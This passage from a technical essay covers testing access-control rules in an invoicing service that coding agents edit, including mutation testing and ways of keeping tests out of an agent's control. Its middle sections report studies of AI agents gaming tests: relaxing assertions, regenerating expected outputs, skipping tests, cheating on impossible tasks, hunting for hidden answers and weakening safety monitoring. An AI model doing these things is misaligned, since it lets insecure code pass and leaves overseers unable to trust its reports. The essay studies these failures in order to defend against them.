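The score also depends on which mutants the team makes. Adding 50 obvious weakenings that the tests detect would raise it from 42/46 to 92/96, or 96%, without improving any test. Every mutant counts equally, whether it opens one cell or 36. Because the mutants start from the current code, the score does not account for holes that are already there. The list of surviving mutants is more useful than the percentage, since each one points to a particular request, kind of data or rule that the tests lack.

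### Redundant checks and running time

Before adding a test for a surviving mutant, the team has to know that the mutant changes behaviour. Equivalent mutants, which behave the same as the original, are common in access control because rules overlap. One of Martin and Xie's Fedora policies contained two identical parts, so removing the rule from either had no effect. In Mouelhi and colleagues' library policy, one rule lets students borrow books on working days and another forbids it on holidays. If the library's system denies by default, deleting the prohibition changes nothing.

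For rules in a policy language, a solver can usually determine whether a mutant is equivalent to the original. Margrave took about 45 minutes to process Martin and Xie's 906 mutants and could not analyse many conditions, whereas Cedar's solver typically takes a fraction of a second per query. No program can always decide whether two versions of ordinary code are equivalent, so a person often has to check.

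Labelling a surviving mutant as equivalent when it isn't hides a gap in the tests. If the team mislabels all four survivors this way, its score becomes 42/42, or 100%. Language models can help with the labelling but also make this mistake. Of the mutants that Meta's system called equivalent, 21% did change behaviour, and the system recognised fewer than half of those that really were equivalent. With simple filtering beforehand, the 21% fell to 5%, and the system recognised 96% of the equivalent mutants.

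Some equivalent mutants are still worth examining. Suppose the service compares companies both in the route and through row-level security in the database. Deleting either check leaves access unchanged, so the score excludes both mutants. An agent might then remove the route's check as redundant, and a later edit might disable the database's check. Only the second edit could fail an access test. A team that wants both layers should test each with the other disabled. Mutants that combine two changes can do this, and Pretschner and colleagues proposed studying them in future work.

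Running the mutants takes time because the service has to restart for each one. If a restart takes 20 seconds and 400 requests take another 20, 50 mutants take 33 minutes. At that rate, an application with 220 routes and four mutants per route would need almost ten hours on one machine. Rules in a policy language are much faster to test. The auction site's policy had 736 possible requests, and at Cedar's usual speed an engine could decide all of them for 1,000 mutants in about seven seconds, plus the time to load each policy.

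A team can also run fewer mutants. Martin and Xie cite research on ordinary programs in which a random 10% of the mutants was only 16% less effective than the full set. They also cite research in which five of 22 mutation operators gave nearly the same results with a quarter of the work for small programs, and as little as a fiftieth for larger ones. A fixed sample is risky for access control, because it might leave out the one route that no test covers. The team could run a different tenth each night, and run all the mutants for a route whenever someone edits that route or its tests.

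## Keeping the tests out of the agent's control

An edit that loosens access can also loosen the test that should catch it, and then even a perfect mutation score is no protection. This can happen without any harmful intent, because an agent usually stops when the build passes, and changing a test can be the quickest way to make it pass.

| Change to the tests | Why an agent might make it | What the tests then miss |
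|---|---|---|
| Relaxing an assertion to accept any reply, not only "access denied" | The wording of the error message has changed | Requests that the service now allows |
| Regenerating the stored table of decisions | The table no longer matches the code | Every cell that the edit opened |
| Skipping a test | It has timed out twice | Any hole that only this test covers |
| Giving the test viewer an accountant's role | A set-up step has to create an invoice | Holes that give viewers too much access |
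| Leaving a new route out of the inventory | The test has no valid request for it | Any hole on that route |

For example, after its edit to "read invoice", the agent might rerun the script that writes the table of decisions. The table would then allow the same three cells that the edit opened, so the next comparison would show no difference. A reviewer could still notice the three changed lines, but people tend to skim generated files.

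### How often agents change tests

Agents often edit tests, mostly for good reasons. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 23% of agents' commits added or changed test files, compared with 13% of other commits. Of the agents' test commits, 36% added mocks (stand-ins for real components), compared with 26% of other test commits. If an access test mocks the code that decides whether to allow access, it no longer tests that decision.

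Agents also change fixtures, the shared code that sets up test users and data, fairly often. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), 15.1% of 11,640 test edits by agents changed fixtures or other helper code. Agents seem to delete tests only rarely. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 472 performance fixes in which agents had changed test files, and only three removed tests. But most of the existing test files that the agent Codex changed were stored expected outputs that it had regenerated, all in one project. Regenerating these files is normal when a program's output changes on purpose, but doing so after an edit that loosens access control would record the insecure behavior as correct.

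The most reassuring evidence comes from *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), which followed four agents through 504 ordinary coding steps. No agent marked a test to be skipped, and no agent's version passed its own tests while failing the original ones.

### When the task and the tests conflict

Agents behave much worse when they can't pass the tests honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in two coding benchmarks so that no correct solution could pass. The instructions told agents to stop and report any faulty test, so an agent could pass only by disobeying them and either changing the tests or bending its code to fit them. When the alteration made one expected value wrong, GPT-5 did this on 76% of tasks taken from real software projects, but on only 2.9% of short programming problems. The exact rates for the real projects are uncertain. *It's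 Just a Small Weapon* (2026) later left out 120 of the 696 altered tasks because the alteration had broken the test file.

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave newer models 20 small tasks, each with one test that contradicted the specification. Each model made 120 attempts, with instructions not to change the test file.

| Model | Cheated | Edited the test file | Cheated but clearly explained the conflict |
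|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 0 | 19 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 18 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 0 | 70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | – |

How often a model cheats depends heavily on the set-up. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated here, but it cheated on 21.7% of another set of impossible tasks in *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026). METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. It too believes that prompts and task wording affect cheating rates.

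Rates in everyday work are far lower. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one of every 400 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. That figure covers all kinds of misbehaviour, such as uploading sensitive data to unapproved services, so the rate for tampering with tests should be even lower.

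Most coding tasks don't conflict with any test, which helps explain the gap between 86% and one in 400. An access invariant creates a conflict whenever somebody asks for access that it forbids. If an outside accountant complains about being locked out of "read invoice", no edit can both satisfy the complaint and pass a test that correctly checks tenant isolation. The rates on impossible tasks are probably the better guide to such edits, which the invariants exist to stop. The parallel is imperfect because the benchmarks use tests that are wrong, whereas here the test is right and the complaint is wrong.

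Giving the agent an acceptable way to stop takes little effort and often reduces cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Ozer and Nti added a short instruction to leave a contradictory test failing and report the conflict, and none of the seven models cheated in 280 further attempts. The invoicing team could tell its agents that the access rules take priority over the task and that reporting a conflict is an acceptable result.

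An agent can still edit the tests after being told not to. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

### Separating the tests from the edit

A safer arrangement treats the agent's work as something to examine and takes everything else from a trusted copy:

```
take the agent's edit, without any changes to protected files
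build the service from source in a fresh container
list its routes from the running framework
run the approved invariants from a second container
block the merge unless every expected test ran and passed
```

All the files that define or run the tests should be stored where the agent cannot write, such as in a separate repository. These are the rules, the lists of grants and public routes, the generator, the fixtures, the table of decisions and the script that runs the tests. This requires extra coordination because the tests log in, create invoices and read the database. If an agent renames a database column, the tests stop working until somebody with access to the other repository updates them.

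A person responsible for the access rules should approve every change to these files. On GitHub, a CODEOWNERS file can list who must review particular files, and OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* recommends using it for sensitive ones. OWASP also tells reviewers to look for deleted tests, weakened assertions and new mocks, and suggests an automatic warning when the number of assertions falls. That warning would not fire if a strict assertion were replaced by a lax one, or if a test user's role were changed from viewer to accountant. The agent also needs its own account without approval rights, so that it can't approve its own changes.

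Approval takes the reviewer's time, and too many requests lead to the careless approvals described earlier. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety*, a guide to controls for coding agents, calls this "consent fatigue". Access rules should change less often than code, so the workload may be manageable, but somebody has to read the seven lines that every new route in the invoicing service adds to the table of decisions.

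AuraForge, the system described earlier that writes security tests, is a working example of trusted execution. Wang and colleagues wait until the agent has finished, then add the security tests in a fresh container and discard any changes the agent made to files the tests use. The graders in *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long coding tasks, also rebuild the program from its source instead of trusting a compiled copy the agent left. They give no credit if the build fails or the time runs out, or if fewer tests run than expected, because a skipped test could otherwise look like a pass.

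If building the service in a clean environment takes five minutes and testing it takes one, 40 edits a day use four hours of machine time. Running the service and the tests in separate containers adds some set-up work, but it keeps the agent's code from changing the test program's files or memory.

The script that gets the list of routes from the framework should also run from the trusted side, so that the agent can't alter it. The script can still miss a route that the agent's code serves outside the framework. To block such routes, the team can put the service behind a gateway that forwards only requests for approved routes, so no other route is reachable from outside. New routes then won't work until somebody approves them, and scheduled jobs still need their own inventory.

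A failing or missing result has to block the merge, and the agent must not be able to change the setting that requires the check. AWS suggests blocking edits to the main branch but only warning on branches where work is still in progress. It also cautions against checks so irritating that teams bypass them. If 1% of test runs fail for unrelated reasons, a team with 40 edits a day will have about two false blocks in a five-day week. The team will need an emergency override. Only a named person should be able to use it, and each use should be recorded.

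### Which tests the agent should see

Locking the tests stops an agent from editing them, but it can still fit its code to them. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, only 27 of the 467 cheating attempts involved an edit to the test file. In access control, an agent that sees a test using an open invoice might add a company check that applies only to open invoices.

Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, partly because an agent is unlikely to match a wrong answer it has never seen. However, the agents also solved fewer of the unaltered tasks. Letting them read the tests but not change them restored their performance on those tasks. It also stopped them from tampering with the test files, but not from cheating in other ways.

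There is a good case for telling the agent which access rules it must not break. AWS recommends giving agents the security invariants as plain-language instructions at the start of each session, but warns that these encourage safe code without guaranteeing it. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues described earlier, agents repeated a type of flaw far less often when the prompt spelled out what the code had to check. A hidden rule is also a poor test of whether an agent generalises, because if nobody has told it that accountants may not approve their own invoices, a failure shows only that it lacked the information.

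The team can therefore publish the rules but keep the test cases hidden. Property-based tests suit this well because the agent can know the rule that no company may read another's invoices, but not which companies, users and invoices the generator will create. Similarly, some of the graders' tests in *Multi-step SWE* come from public collections whose answers an agent could copy, so the graders also use altered versions with answers the agent has never seen.

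Held-back cases don't stay secret for long, because a useful failure message has to describe the request that went wrong. Feedback also has mixed effects. When Zhong and colleagues let agents submit several times and see which tests had failed, the average success rate on solvable tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but cheating on impossible ones rose from 33% to 38%. The team should replace the held-back cases regularly and send an edit to a person after a few failed attempts.

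The test cases also have to be out of the agent's reach, since agents look for answers even when told not to. Wang and colleagues found this in 16% of runs where the project's history and the internet were available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, during training, a classifier flagged recent Claude models for trying to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes on a set of shared tasks. Such attempts rarely succeeded. On a large family of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models.

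### Ten programs from one specification

If the agent can't change the rules and tests, the code matters less, because a team could in principle throw it away and have an agent write it again. Di Santi (2026), in *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code*, tried this with a small authorization program. Its frozen specification set out a fixed table of rules, denied anything no rule allowed, and let a prohibition override a permission. Two of the rules conflicted, to test the override.

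The model GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the program ten times in a language close to machine code, without access to its earlier attempts. Di Santi then compared each program's decisions with those of a separately written reference program. All ten programs matched the reference on 12 standard and boundary cases, eight invalid requests and 1,000 random ones.

Ten successes are weak evidence of how often such a program would fail. If each new program has a chance $f$ of failing the test, the chance that ten in a row pass is $(1-f)^{10}$. That is still 5% when $f$ is about 0.26, so the true failure rate could be one in four. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, Di Santi would need 299 programs without a failure. The thousands of random requests don't help, because they all test the same ten programs.

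The random requests give some information about each program, but they could miss a rare hole. Only one request in 1,400 would expose the hole that affected only archived invoices, so 1,000 random requests would miss it about half the time.

One model also wrote all ten programs from one prompt, so they may share weaknesses that another model or prompt would not produce. Each program was a single function with no database, login sessions or web routes, and nobody later asked an agent to edit it under pressure from a complaint. The reference program followed the same specification, so if that specification had allowed a request that the owners wanted to deny, all ten programs could have allowed it and still passed.

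## How complete the rules can be

Even a faithful program and locked tests protect only what the rules cover. In the invoicing service, a hole can get past the rules if nobody stated what the owners want, nobody listed the place where the data leaks, the tests never create the data that would expose the hole, or the rule is wrong.

| Gap | Example | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated intent | Nobody has decided whether viewers may see disputed invoices | Denying by default, and asking the owners about concrete cases |
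| Unlisted surface | A cache hands company B's invoice to company A | Searching from the data as well as from the routes |
| Missing states and fields | The generator never archives an invoice | Counting the values that the tests used |
| Wrong rule | Two blank companies count as the same company | Mutants, matching permissions and a replay of past requests |

Unstated intent is the hardest gap to close, because no program can supply a decision that the owners never made. In BAC-BENCH, models more often misjudged whom a check should stop than where to put it. Denying access by default helps because people complain when they lack a permission they need, and the owners then have to decide whether to grant it. But this works only for distinctions that the list of grants makes. If the list lets viewers read invoices, they can read disputed invoices too, and nobody will complain about the extra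 access.

Surfaces are the places where data can leave the program or change, and a team that starts from the routes will miss some. Suppose a cache stores each reply to "read invoice" under the invoice's address. After B's accountant opens invoice 512, the cache can serve the same reply to A's accountant without running the company check. A live connection can leak data in a similar way if it keeps sending updates to somebody whose access has ended. The team can also find unlisted surfaces in the log of database accesses it uses to test complete mediation, if each entry identifies the surface that issued the query. The cache will not show up there because requests it answers never reach the database, so a test has to request the invoice first as its owner and then as an outsider.

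### From 84 cells to 4,200

The grid of 84 cells ignores the state of an invoice and its separate fields. If an invoice can be a draft, sent, paid, disputed or archived, and has ten fields, the grid grows to

$$84 \times 5 \times 10 = 4{,}200 \text{ cells}.$$

Some of these cells, such as the one for deleting a single field of an invoice, make little sense, so 4,200 is an upper limit. Two general rules cover most of the cells.

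| Cells | Number | What settles them |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous callers and people from other companies | 2,400 | Tenant isolation |
| Own company, but the role lacks the route | 600 | The list of grants |
| Own company, and the role has the route | 1,200 | Decisions about states and fields |

The owners can make 150 decisions instead of 1,200 if the visible fields depend only on the role and the permitted states depend on the role and the route. Three roles and ten fields need 30 decisions, and the 24 allowed role-route pairs need 120 more. Many of the decisions will have the same answer.

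The shortcut fails when a rule depends on both a field and a state, as in "Accountants may change the amount until the invoice is sent" or "Viewers see bank details only on unpaid invoices". Each such rule needs its own decision and test.

General rules also cover most cells added later. A sixth invoice state adds 840 cells, and tenant isolation and the list of grants determine 600 of them. Somebody must decide the other 240, and the tests will exercise the new state only if somebody adds it to the generator. Row-level security can similarly close part of the surface gap, since it also covers jobs that nobody listed.

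### Programs that pass every test they can see

Liang and colleagues measured how much a set of tests can miss. Their system, SecTDD, published in August 2026, gives a language model security tests while it writes code. For each task, they grouped the tests by the kind of behaviour or attack involved, then showed the model some kinds and hid the others. A hidden attack might therefore use a different encoding or deeper nesting than the visible ones, rather than just different numbers.

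The experiment had 2,705 runs, each from a first prompt to a final program, on 31 tasks from three benchmarks. Four of the five models were Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the other was DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A program succeeded only if it passed all the hidden tests, which covered security and ordinary function.

Showing the model all the visible tests at the start raised the success rate by an average of 19.3 percentage points across nine pairings of model and benchmark. The largest gain was from 22.2% to 73.3%. Showing the tests lowered the success rate in two pairings, in one case from 89.1% to 81.8%.

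| What the model received | Programs passing all visible tests | Of these, failing a hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| The task description | 213 | 12 (5.6%) |
| The description and all visible tests | 389 | 73 (18.8%) |
| The description, then the full logs of failed tests | 360 | 49 (13.6%) |
| The description, then a short report on selected failures | 360 | 50 (13.9%) |

Each row represents 465 attempts. Showing the model the tests was worthwhile, since it raised the number of programs that passed both sets from 201 to 316. But passing the visible tests became weaker evidence, because the model had written its code with those tests in view. This is another reason to hold back some of the cases from an agent.

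Reporting failures to the model also helped. Starting from the same first attempts, the short reports fixed 80 failing programs and broke none that had already succeeded. The full logs fixed 83 and broke three. Neither can help when no visible test fails. In one pairing, every program that DeepSeek wrote with the tests in view passed them all, so the system never asked for a revision, yet 18.2% of those programs failed a hidden test. Catching those failures would require a new kind of test.

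These percentages don't transfer directly to access control. All the tasks were Python functions or small components, with none of the shared state of a large application, and some hidden failures were ordinary bugs. With only 31 tasks, none of the differences between methods was statistically significant. A web application has many more kinds of behaviour that tests can miss, so a team's share of missed failures may be higher than 5.6%.

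### Real attacks that rules would have stopped

The best records of real attacks come from smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. If a transaction breaks a rule, the contract cancels it before it has any effect. Every past transaction is public, so researchers can check which ones a rule would have blocked.

*Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied 27 attacks on the Ethereum blockchain that each cost more than $300,000. The researchers collected 23 rule templates, such as "only certain addresses may call this function" or "no withdrawal exceeds this amount". They used a program to fill in the details for each contract from the first 70% of its transaction history, then tested the resulting rules on the remaining transactions and on the attack.

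Two forms of invariant did best alone, each stopping 18 of the 27 attacks. One limited the computing budget available when a function starts, but the researchers judged that attackers could have evaded it in 17 of the 18 cases by changing a setting. The other limited the values that determine how much money moves. Attackers could have adapted to it and kept their profits in six of the 18 cases, leaving 12 in which they could not.

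Combining rules worked better. The strictest combination stopped 23 of the 27 attacks but blocked 3.99% of legitimate transactions. A milder one stopped 20 and blocked 0.28%. At those rates, a service with 10,000 legitimate requests a day would wrongly deny 399 or 28 of them. Both results are probably somewhat better than they would be on new attacks, because Chen and colleagues chose the best combinations using the same 27 attacks.

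This evidence is only loosely related to web access control. Access control was the listed cause of only three of the 27 attacks, and many of the others manipulated prices. The rules closest to an access list, which were learned from a function's usual callers, stopped three to eight attacks, depending on the version.

People who know the attack can write much more specific rules. In *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals*, Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues (2026) wrote one rule for each of 28 real attacks, and all 28 rules worked. That score means little by itself because they kept only the cases in which they had succeeded. They failed to write a rule for another 25 attacks, which they attribute to limited time and knowledge of the contracts. They therefore succeeded in 28 of 53 cases, with full hindsight and up to eight hours per writer for each case.

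They then replayed 108,637 earlier transactions against the new rules, and 98.3% had the same outcome as before. But two of the four access-control rules disrupted most of the earlier use of their function, and the users affected were honest. One of these rules let only the contract's governing account call the "earn" function. It would have blocked 88 of 93 earlier calls, all from a routine maintenance bot.

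Before a team enforces a new access rule, it can use the same kind of replay, running last month's requests against the rule and reviewing each one the rule would have denied. The nightly export, for instance, might turn out to use an account nobody had listed.

### Rules learned from code or logs

Inferring rules from existing behaviour saves work, but the result is only as good as the access it learns from. One common measure that Shen describes is confidence, the share of past cases in which a suspected rule held:

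$$\text{confidence}(S \Rightarrow T) = \frac{\text{records with both } S \text{ and } T}{\text{records with } S}.$$

Let $S$ mean that a request to read an invoice succeeded, and $T$ that the caller and the invoice had the same company. Suppose the agent's edit has been live for a week, and 40 of 10,000 successful reads were of another company's invoices. The confidence is 99.6%, so the program correctly proposes tenant isolation and reports the 40 exceptions. If an attacker has also downloaded 30,000 invoices from other companies, the confidence falls to about 25% and the program proposes no rule, because heavier exploitation makes cross-company reads look more normal.

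Other methods fail differently. Shen describes Bazz, a tool that compares people in the same group and reports anyone whose access differs from the others'. It could find one viewer with an admin's permissions, but not an edit that gives those permissions to every viewer, because the viewers would all have the same access. A language model that summarises the code has the same weakness. After the edit to "read invoice", it could accurately write that any logged-in user may read any invoice, and a hurried owner might approve that as a rule.

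A smart contract's transaction history can contain attacks. In a contract named APEMAGA, anyone could destroy tokens in someone else's account. Bobadilla and colleagues found 11 calls to the faulty function before the known attack, ten of which had exploited the same flaw. A rule learned from that history would have treated the exploit as the function's normal use. Chen and colleagues found that two transactions they had counted as false alarms were earlier attacks that nobody had reported.

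Existing tools also produce far too many rules. InvCon+, which learns rules from transaction history, generated an average of 2,054 per contract in tests by Chen and colleagues. Enforcing all of them stopped three attacks but also blocked 73.55% of legitimate transactions.

Bobadilla and colleagues tested whether three tools could rediscover their 28 handwritten rules. InvCon+ and its predecessor found none. FLAMES, a language model trained on checks from more than 500,000 contracts, found two, including the missing ownership check in APEMAGA. Conventions from other programs may therefore reveal a hole that looks normal in a program's own history, though one example is weak evidence.

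Inferred rules are most useful as questions. For example, an owner can answer this one in a minute: "Every successful read but 40 stayed within one company. Should those 40 have succeeded?" The team should not enforce an inferred rule, or treat the access it permits as approved, until somebody has answered.

### When the rule is wrong

Even experts who prove their programs correct make mistakes in stating what "correct" means. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems that keep copies of data consistent across several machines (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). The systems' developers had proved them correct with a computer's help.

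They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in the tools that run the proofs, and two were in the specifications. They found none in the proved protocols, although mature systems without proofs had 12 protocol bugs reported in a single year, so the proofs had clearly worked.

The specification for a system called IronFleet did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, although the code did so. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that safeguard by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. A coding agent could likewise remove an access check that the rules don't mention without being detected. IronFleet's developers disputed that this gap was a bug because they understood the promised property differently. No proof could settle that disagreement about intent.

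The other faulty specification contained a check that could never fail. It was meant to confirm that a photo existed once a post announced it, but it looked at the post again, and the program had just established that the post wasn't empty. An access test can make the same mistake:

```
for each invoice in reply:
    if invoice.company == caller.company:
        assert invoice.company == caller.company
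```

This test passes no matter how many of other companies' invoices the reply contains. A reader may well miss the mistake, but it becomes obvious when every mutant that opens an invoice to another company survives. Fonseca and colleagues recommend essentially the same remedy, which they call "negative testing". Their tool randomly disables parts of a program and reports any version that still passes verification.

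The tools that run the checks also need testing. In IronFleet, if the program that searched for proofs crashed, another tool could report that the code had passed, even when the code asserted something false. A team can guard against this by regularly submitting an edit that the checks should reject, such as one that removes the company check, and confirming that the system blocks it.

Stating the access policy a second time, as test rules, protects the service because a hole opens unnoticed only if the code and the rule are both wrong in the same way. If only the code is wrong, the test fails, and if only the rule is wrong, the code still blocks unauthorized users. Matching mistakes are more likely when one person or model writes both the code and the rule from the same misunderstanding.

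### Whether a right can ever leak

The owners might want a guarantee that no sequence of requests, however long, can let a viewer at company A read company B's invoices. No test gives that guarantee. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no algorithm can settle questions of this kind for every access system whose rights can change.

Their model is a table with a row for each subject, such as a user or a running program, and a column for each object. Each cell holds the rights that the subject has over the object. Commands change the table. A command may first require certain rights to be present, and then it carries out a fixed list of steps, each of which adds or removes a right or creates or destroys a subject or an object. For example:

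```
share_read(giver, receiver, file):
    require that giver owns file
    add "read" to the cell for receiver and file
```

The safety question is whether some sequence of commands, run from a given starting table, can put a particular right into a cell that lacked it. Deliberate sharing by a trusted owner doesn't count as a leak, so the analysis leaves trusted people out.

To prove that no algorithm can predict leaks in every system, Harrison and colleagues showed that the table can simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited tape. Subjects represent the squares of the tape, and rights record the symbols on it and the machine's state. Commands carry out the machine's moves, and creating a subject lengthens the tape. They arranged the commands so that a chosen right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could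 therefore predict whether any computer program will finish, and Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every system, but a team only needs an answer for its own. Harrison and colleagues compare this to programming-language grammars. No algorithm can decide for every grammar whether some sentence has two readings, but most programming languages use a type of grammar for which a standard test gives the answer.

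Restricted access systems can be decidable too. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for systems whose commands each perform a single step, though they considered such systems unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li later corrected the Harrison group's proof of how hard that case is, and the general theorem still stands. Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a system in 1976 that can be decided in time proportional to its size, according to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*.

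The theorem does not apply to comparing two Cedar policies, which is a much narrower problem. The solver considers one request at a time, the rules stay fixed while it searches, and no commands create new users. The result therefore does not show whether some series of requests could give a viewer the admin role.

Fixing the number of users and objects also makes the question decidable, because the table then has a finite number of possible contents. Checking them all can still be impractical, since even six users, ten invoices and three rights give 180 yes-or-no entries, and so $2^{180}$ possible tables.

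A better approach is to show that no single request can break the rule. Let $I(s)$ mean that the rule holds in state $s$, let $s_0$ be the starting state, and let $\text{next}(s, q)$ be the state after request $q$. If

$$I(s_0) \quad\text{and}\quad I(s) \Rightarrow I(\text{next}(s, q)) \ \text{ for every } s \text{ and } q,$$

then the rule holds after any number of requests. For the invoicing service, $I$ could state that everyone with a role at company B received it from one of B's admins. A team that cannot prove the second condition can test it, by generating many states that satisfy the rule, sending one request to each and checking the rule again. Some true rules will fail this test because of states that the service can never reach, and the team then has to add a further condition to exclude them.

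All this is fairly simple because the service has three fixed roles. It becomes harder if customers can define their own roles and let others assign them, because the service then starts to resemble the general systems in the theorem.

### A few rules or endless exceptions

The optimistic view is that a short list of rules prevents the worst harm. In the larger grid, tenant isolation alone accounts for 2,400 of the 3,000 cells that the first two rules forbid. Near and Jackson's seven patterns were enough to expose real bugs in many applications. The milder combination of smart-contract rules stopped 20 of 27 attacks while blocking very few honest users.

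Sceptics can point out that most rules in real programs are not general. Of the 2,181 rules that Chen and colleagues collected from 63 professionally audited smart-contract projects, 1,098 were specific to one system and only 826 fitted any of the study's eight shared categories. The 28 successful rules by Bobadilla and colleagues also varied, with at most eight of any one type.

Exceptions also weaken the general rules. Suppose the owners change their minds and let outside accounting firms read their clients' invoices:

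```
allowed(c, "read invoice", x) implies
    c.company == x.company or x.company in c.clients
```

The rule is still short, but it now depends on the list of clients. If an accounting firm can add a company to its own list, it can read that company's invoices without breaking the rule. The team needs a second rule that only a company's own admin may add it to a firm's list, and tests for what happens when the contract ends. With a dozen such exceptions, the tenant isolation rule could end up forbidding very little.

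The sceptics and the optimists are largely counting different things. The sceptics are right that most of the rules cover business exceptions, which will take up most of the work. The optimists have the better case when counting people harmed, because a hole in the separation between companies can expose every customer, whereas a mistake about one field usually affects one company. Some mistakes within a single company can still do serious damage, such as letting an accountant approve an invoice they wrote themselves. A team should start with the few general rules and then add specific ones in order of the damage a mistake would do.

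None of these studies measured how many real access flaws in web applications a short list of rules would catch. Researchers could find out by writing rules for the six applications in BAC-BENCH before looking at the flaws, then counting how many of the 46 flaws the rules detect.

### Reporting coverage

A statement such as "all access tests pass" conceals every gap described here. A short table is more informative:

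| What to report | Example for the invoicing service |
|---|---|
| Surfaces listed | 12 routes from the framework and one nightly export found by hand; nobody has examined the cache |
| Rules per surface | Tenant isolation and the list of grants on every route; only tenant isolation on the export |
| Data generated | All five states and nine of the ten fields, since the tests cannot search scanned attachments |
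| Mutants detected | 54 of 58, with a description of each survivor |
| Known exclusions | Gaps in the invoice numbers reveal roughly how many invoices other companies issue; the owners accepted this in May |

The team should not combine these entries into one percentage. The mutation score, for example, would stay at 54 of 58 even if the service had three more surfaces that nobody had listed.

The number of unlisted surfaces is unknown, but a team can estimate it with a method that biologists use to count animals. Two people search the program separately. If they find $n_1$ and $n_2$ surfaces, with $m$ on both lists, the total is roughly

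$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose two people search a larger service for jobs, exports and sockets. One finds 15, the other finds 12, and 10 are on both lists. Together they have found 17, and the estimated total is 18, so they have probably missed at least one. The estimate will be too low if both people overlook the same kinds of surface, as Duarte and colleagues did in both of their searches.

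Each exclusion needs a date, the name of the person who accepted it and the reason, because an exclusion that is harmless today may not stay harmless. If the scanned attachments contain only delivery notes, leaving them out of the tests carries little risk, but an agent might later add a feature that stores signed contracts in the same field. The reviewer of that edit can then see from the recorded reason that the tests have never searched the field.
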